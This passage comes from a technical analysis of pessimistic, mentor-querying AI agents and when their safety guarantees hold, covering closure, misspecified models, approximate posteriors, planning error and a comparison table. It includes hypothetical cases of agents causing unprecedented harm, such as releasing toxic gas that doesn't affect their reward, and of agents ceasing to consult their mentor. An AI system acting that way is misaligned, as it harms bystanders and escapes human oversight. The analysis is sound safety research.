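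With c = 0.1 and w = 0.01, limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires β = 0.99995. If mentor-led data raise w to 0.5 before the agent takes over, β = 0.9975 is enough.

But mentor-led data can't raise c, and 0.1 is optimistically high. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, c = 0.1 means the code for detecting E adds only about three bits. If it adds 20 bits, c is about one in a million, and meeting the 5% limit requires β = 0.999999976 even with w = 0.5.

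w also has a ceiling, because the data can't reduce the weight of the copies relative to the truth. Suppose the class contains copies for 1,000 events that haven't happened, each with c = 0.1. Together the copies have 100 times the weight of the truth, so the truth can never have more than 1/101 of the posterior. No amount of mentoring would bring the required β below about 0.99995.

In return, one bound covers many events, so the designers don't have to add up a separate chance of failure for each. The proof tracks only the weight of μ. While that weight stays above (1 − β)/c, the plausible set contains the copy for every event that hasn't happened and has a relative weight of at least c.

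The proof applies equally to good and bad events. Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary, "Change is useless", by which, with the same probability, the agent sees no benefit in any plan that causes an unprecedented event, whether that is the first cure for a disease or the first disaster. The agent can do something new only when the matching copy has too little weight to enter the plausible set. A β high enough to rule out complicated disasters therefore also rules out improvements that are equally complicated to detect.

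### Closure

A finite class can contain the true model without containing μ′. Suppose an agent in a chemical plant has two world-models. Both assign a value of 0.5 to a familiar lever, but the first assigns 0.9 to an untried lever and the second assigns it 0.8. The first model is correct, and the untried lever also releases a toxic gas, which doesn't affect the agent's reward.

At every β, the pessimistic value of the untried lever is at least 0.8, so the agent pulls it. If the agent expects its mentor to pull the familiar lever, X is only 0.5 and the agent doesn't ask first. It outperforms its mentor and makes no queries, so the other two guarantees hold even though the agent causes the first gas leak.

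We can now add a copy of the first model, with a weight of 0.01, in which reward stops after the leak. At any β above 0.99, the plausible set includes this copy, so the untried lever has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent pulls the familiar lever.

The missing condition is *closure*. For every world-model in the class and every event the designers want to cover, the class must also contain a copy of that model with its reward cut off after the event. The proof uses only the copy of the true model, but nobody knows in advance which model is true. Cohen and Hutter point out that their theorem would hold for any class with this property.

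Their limit on computing time gives their own class this property, as long as a program can check for E quickly enough. For example, if world-models may use total time proportional to t² over t steps, each check may take time proportional to t, which is long enough to reread the whole history. All the checks together then take time proportional to t², so the copy stays within the limit.

A finite class doesn't automatically contain copies of the true model with added checks. If the class is every program of up to 1,000 bits and the true model takes 900, there is room for copies whose checks add at most 100 bits. If the true model takes all 1,000 bits, the class may contain no such copies. Context trees have a related problem, since their short memory usually prevents them from representing whether E has ever happened.

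Designers could instead add the copies by hand. With 1,000 world-models and 20 events, they would need 20,000 copies, which a program could handle. But anyone who can write a program that detects E from the history and the proposed action can forbid the actions that trigger it, without adding copies. A hand-made list also loses the theorem's coverage of events nobody thought to list.

### A world outside the class

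All three guarantees also assume that the truth is in the class. Otherwise, a Bayesian agent can become certain of something false. This can happen to the imitator when its two models put the chance of True at 1/3 and 2/3 and the real chance is 1/2. Bengio and colleagues show that if an agent with two such models keeps observing flips of a fair coin, its posterior never settles, and each model's weight comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

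At any given moment, though, the agent is usually very confident. After 10,000 flips, one model typically leads the other by 100 doublings, or odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. With β = 0.99, the plausible set has only about a 6% chance of still containing both models. Otherwise it contains a single wrong model, so taking the worst case over the set adds no caution.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the closest model may be badly wrong about the events that matter. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each time someone uses it, and otherwise shows a red or green light with equal probability. Model A is right about the lights but puts the chance of an accident at one in a million. Model B is right about accidents but expects 60% of the lights to be red. Model A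 is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so the posterior will favor it over Model B even though it underestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of 1,000.

The truth diverges from A by about 0.006 nats per use and from B by about 0.020. After 1,000 uses, A typically leads B by a factor of about two million, even though one accident is expected by then. A guardrail with α = 10⁻⁶ would drop B and underestimate the risk a thousandfold.

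*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), an economics paper, considers an agent that repeatedly acts, observes the result and updates its beliefs about a family of models that may not include the truth. Its assumptions imply that every model allows every result that can actually occur. A short list of world-models might not meet this condition. If something happens that every model on the list ruled out, all the weights become zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

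Changing the update rule helps only sometimes, and an agent that doesn't know how its models are wrong can't tell when it will. In an example from *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), a signal appears 2/3 of the time in the true state, but the agent thinks it appears 1/10 of the time in that state and 9/10 of the time in the other. A Bayesian agent becomes certain of the wrong state, with odds of 3.5 billion to 1 after 20 appearances in 30 trials. The paper's alternative rule brings the agent's belief closer to the truth in such cases. But if the agent's two figures are swapped, a Bayesian agent becomes certain of the right state, while an agent using the alternative rule settles at a probability of only 17/24 for it.

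### Hypotheses that leave things open

When the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses, learning theorists usually rely on an *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the world and compares the learner with the best policy on a list. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain that this rarely works well in reinforcement learning because the agent would usually need far too much data. Even in bandit problems, the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of policies, so it is a thousand times larger for a million policies than for one.

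Their alternative is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the world. For each arm, a hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick a different member of the set every time. The truth only has to fit within some hypothesis, not match one exactly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes an extreme case where a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation, puts a lower limit on how well that action turns out on average, and doesn't constrain the outcomes of any other action.

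For one linear version of the problem, Kosoy and Pathak present a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of time steps. Regret is measured against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, rather than the best reward available. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so the method may not extend far.

It doesn't replace a mentor either. A simpler learner in the same paper deliberately plays any arm it has no estimate for yet. This is sensible in a bandit where every mistake is temporary, but a pessimistic agent must avoid it where some mistakes are permanent.

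Aryal and colleagues tested a related idea in a *trap bandit*. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agent assigns a prior weight to each kind of world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
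|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent from a bad prior but led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The true world was always in the agent's class, so this is evidence about wrong priors, not missing hypotheses. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 should be similarly cautious, since its plausible set would initially include the risky worlds even if their combined prior weight were only 1%.

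### Approximate posteriors

When the model class is too large to list, a program can sample models from the posterior and take the worst case over the sample. A model with posterior weight 0.01 is missing from a sample of five with probability 0.95, and from a sample of 300 with probability 0.05. If the program draws 300 new models at every step, it will almost certainly plan without that model at some point in the first 100 steps. To keep the chance of this below 5% over a million steps, the program needs about 1,700 draws per step.

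The safety theorem requires more, because at β = 0.99995 the agent has to account for hypotheses with weights as low as 0.00005. A sample needs about 60,000 draws to have even a 95% chance of including a given hypothesis with that weight.

Raising β can offset some errors in the weights. If the program's weight for μ′ is never less than a tenth of the exact weight, the bound on failure is ten times larger, and raising β from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, compensates for this. Errors that are small in total but large relative to a single weight are more dangerous, because moving 1% of the posterior from one model to another can remove a hypothesis of weight 0.01 altogether.

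The query rule also depends on posterior draws, an idea borrowed from Thompson sampling. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that even very small errors in the posterior can make regret grow linearly with time, because the agent explores too much or too little. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the error shrinks as n^(−a) after n samples, but the regret over T steps grows at least as fast as T^(1−a). The approximation in this counterexample is the exact posterior with a little weight moved to a single point.

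The same kind of error would break the guarantee that the query rate falls to zero. Suppose the approximation always leaves 1% of the weight on a mentor-model that would earn 1, while the agent can count on earning 0.5. With Z uniform between 0 and 2, the agent keeps querying the mentor on 0.25% of steps forever. If the approximation instead leaves out the mentor's true policy, the agent may stop querying while the mentor still earns more, in which case the guarantee of mentor-level performance fails.

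*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) shows where proofs for Thompson sampling use the exact posterior. When the agent samples from the exact posterior, the sampled model and the truth have the same distribution given the data, so the error at the best option cancels on average and the proof has to control only the error at the option the agent chose. With an approximate posterior, the proof has to control both errors. That could be hard for a mentor-querying agent, because the best option may be something only the mentor does, and the agent has little data about it. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) also treats control of these errors as essential for more recent sampling methods.

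*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* proves that forcing some exploration can restore sublinear regret for some kinds of error. A mentor-querying agent could explore by querying its mentor at step t with probability at least 1/√t. That adds at most about 2,000 queries in a million steps, and the query probability can still go to zero. But the theorem is for bandits, so this agent would need its own proof.

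A *fractional posterior* gives each piece of evidence less influence by raising the probability that each model assigned to the history to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) proves a regret bound for Thompson sampling with this change, under a condition on the prior.

The change would also leave the pessimistic agent's safety bound intact. The ratio c stays the same because μ and μ′ still fit the history equally well. The inverse weight of the truth still never rises on average. This is because the average of m(x)/μ(x) is at most 1 whether m is a single model's prediction or the mixture's, and raising the ratio to a power below 1 can't push the average above 1. But wrong models would lose weight more slowly, so the agent would probably ask for help more often.

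When the true model is missing from the agent's model class, the fractional posterior mostly delays failure. In the accident example, a power of 1/2 reduces model A's lead after 1,000 uses from a factor of two million to about 1,400, so the guardrail keeps model B. But with α = 10⁻⁶, the guardrail would still typically drop B after about 1,900 uses instead of about 950.

### Planning error and the zero test

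The safety proof also needs the agent to recognise when every available policy has a pessimistic value of exactly zero. If every action would cause E but the planner mistakenly gives one of them a value of 0.001, the agent takes that action instead of asking its mentor.

Cutting the lookahead short avoids this mistake, because a stream of zero rewards still adds up to zero. Simulating futures separately in each model also avoids it, because every simulation in μ′ returns zero once E has happened. But simulation can cause the opposite error. If a plausible model predicts any reward in only 1% of futures, 100 simulations will miss it 37% of the time, and the agent may ask for help unnecessarily. Learned value functions are a bigger problem, since a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero.

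A threshold can replace the exact test if the designers know how large the planner's errors can be. If each computed value is within e of the true pessimistic value, the agent can ask whenever its best computed value is e or less. It then acts only when that value is above e, so the true pessimistic value is above zero and the action can't cause E while μ′ is in the plausible set. The extra queries should still stop eventually if e is less than half the smallest real reward. For example, if the smallest reward is 0.1, the planner's errors must stay below 0.05.

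A simulation-based planner can meet such a limit only with high probability, not with certainty. If it has a one in a million chance of exceeding the limit at each step, then over a million steps it has a 63% chance of exceeding it at least once. The designers could slowly increase the number of simulations over time to keep the total chance of exceeding the limit small.

Small planning errors can also ruin performance. For example, an agent might have a button that gives a reward of 1 at every step once pressed, while waiting gives almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, pressing now is worth 1, and waiting one step before pressing is worth 0.99. A planner that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best could therefore wait at every step and never press the button. It wouldn't ask its mentor either, because it always expects to do about as well by itself. An error of ε per decision can lower the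 total value by up to ε/(1 − γ), so guaranteeing a value within 0.01 of the best here requires errors of at most 0.0001.

### The approximations compared

In this table, "proved" means a theorem or a direct extension of its proof covers the version described, under the assumptions of that result. "Observed" means an experiment showed the behaviour but no proof applies. "Lost" means the version doesn't have the guarantee, and "unknown" means neither a proof nor a counterexample establishes whether it does. A dash marks systems without a mentor to query. The last column names any different safety guarantee a system has.

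| Approximation | Mentor-level performance | Vanishing queries | Respect for precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pessimistic agent, finite closed class with the truth | proved | proved | proved |
| Same agent, class not closed | proved | proved | lost |
| Same agent, truth missing | lost | lost | lost |
| Same agent, worst case over a few posterior samples | unknown | unknown | lost |
| Algorithm 2, with its stepwise minimum and a closed class | unknown | unknown | proved |
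| MC-AIXI-CTW | – | – | lost |
| BoMAI and Mentee, computed exactly | proved | proved | lost |
| Mentee in the gridworld | observed | observed, with a slow decline | lost |
| Pessimistic imitator, as in the travel agency | proved, with high probability | proved | proved for events the demonstrator would never cause |
| Bandit guardrail, very small α | – | – | proved as a bound on harm |
| Bandit guardrail, larger α | – | – | lost |
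| Quantile agent in the cliff gridworld | observed | observed | observed for falls |
| k-of-N ensemble | – | – | lost |
| Kosoy's delegating agent | proved | proved | proved for traps |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | proved | proved | proved as a bound on extra risk |
| Language model with a KL penalty | – | – | lost |
| Reward maximiser tied to the pessimistic imitator | unknown | unknown | proved for actions the demonstrator would never take |
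| Cautious best-of-N sampling | – | – | lost |
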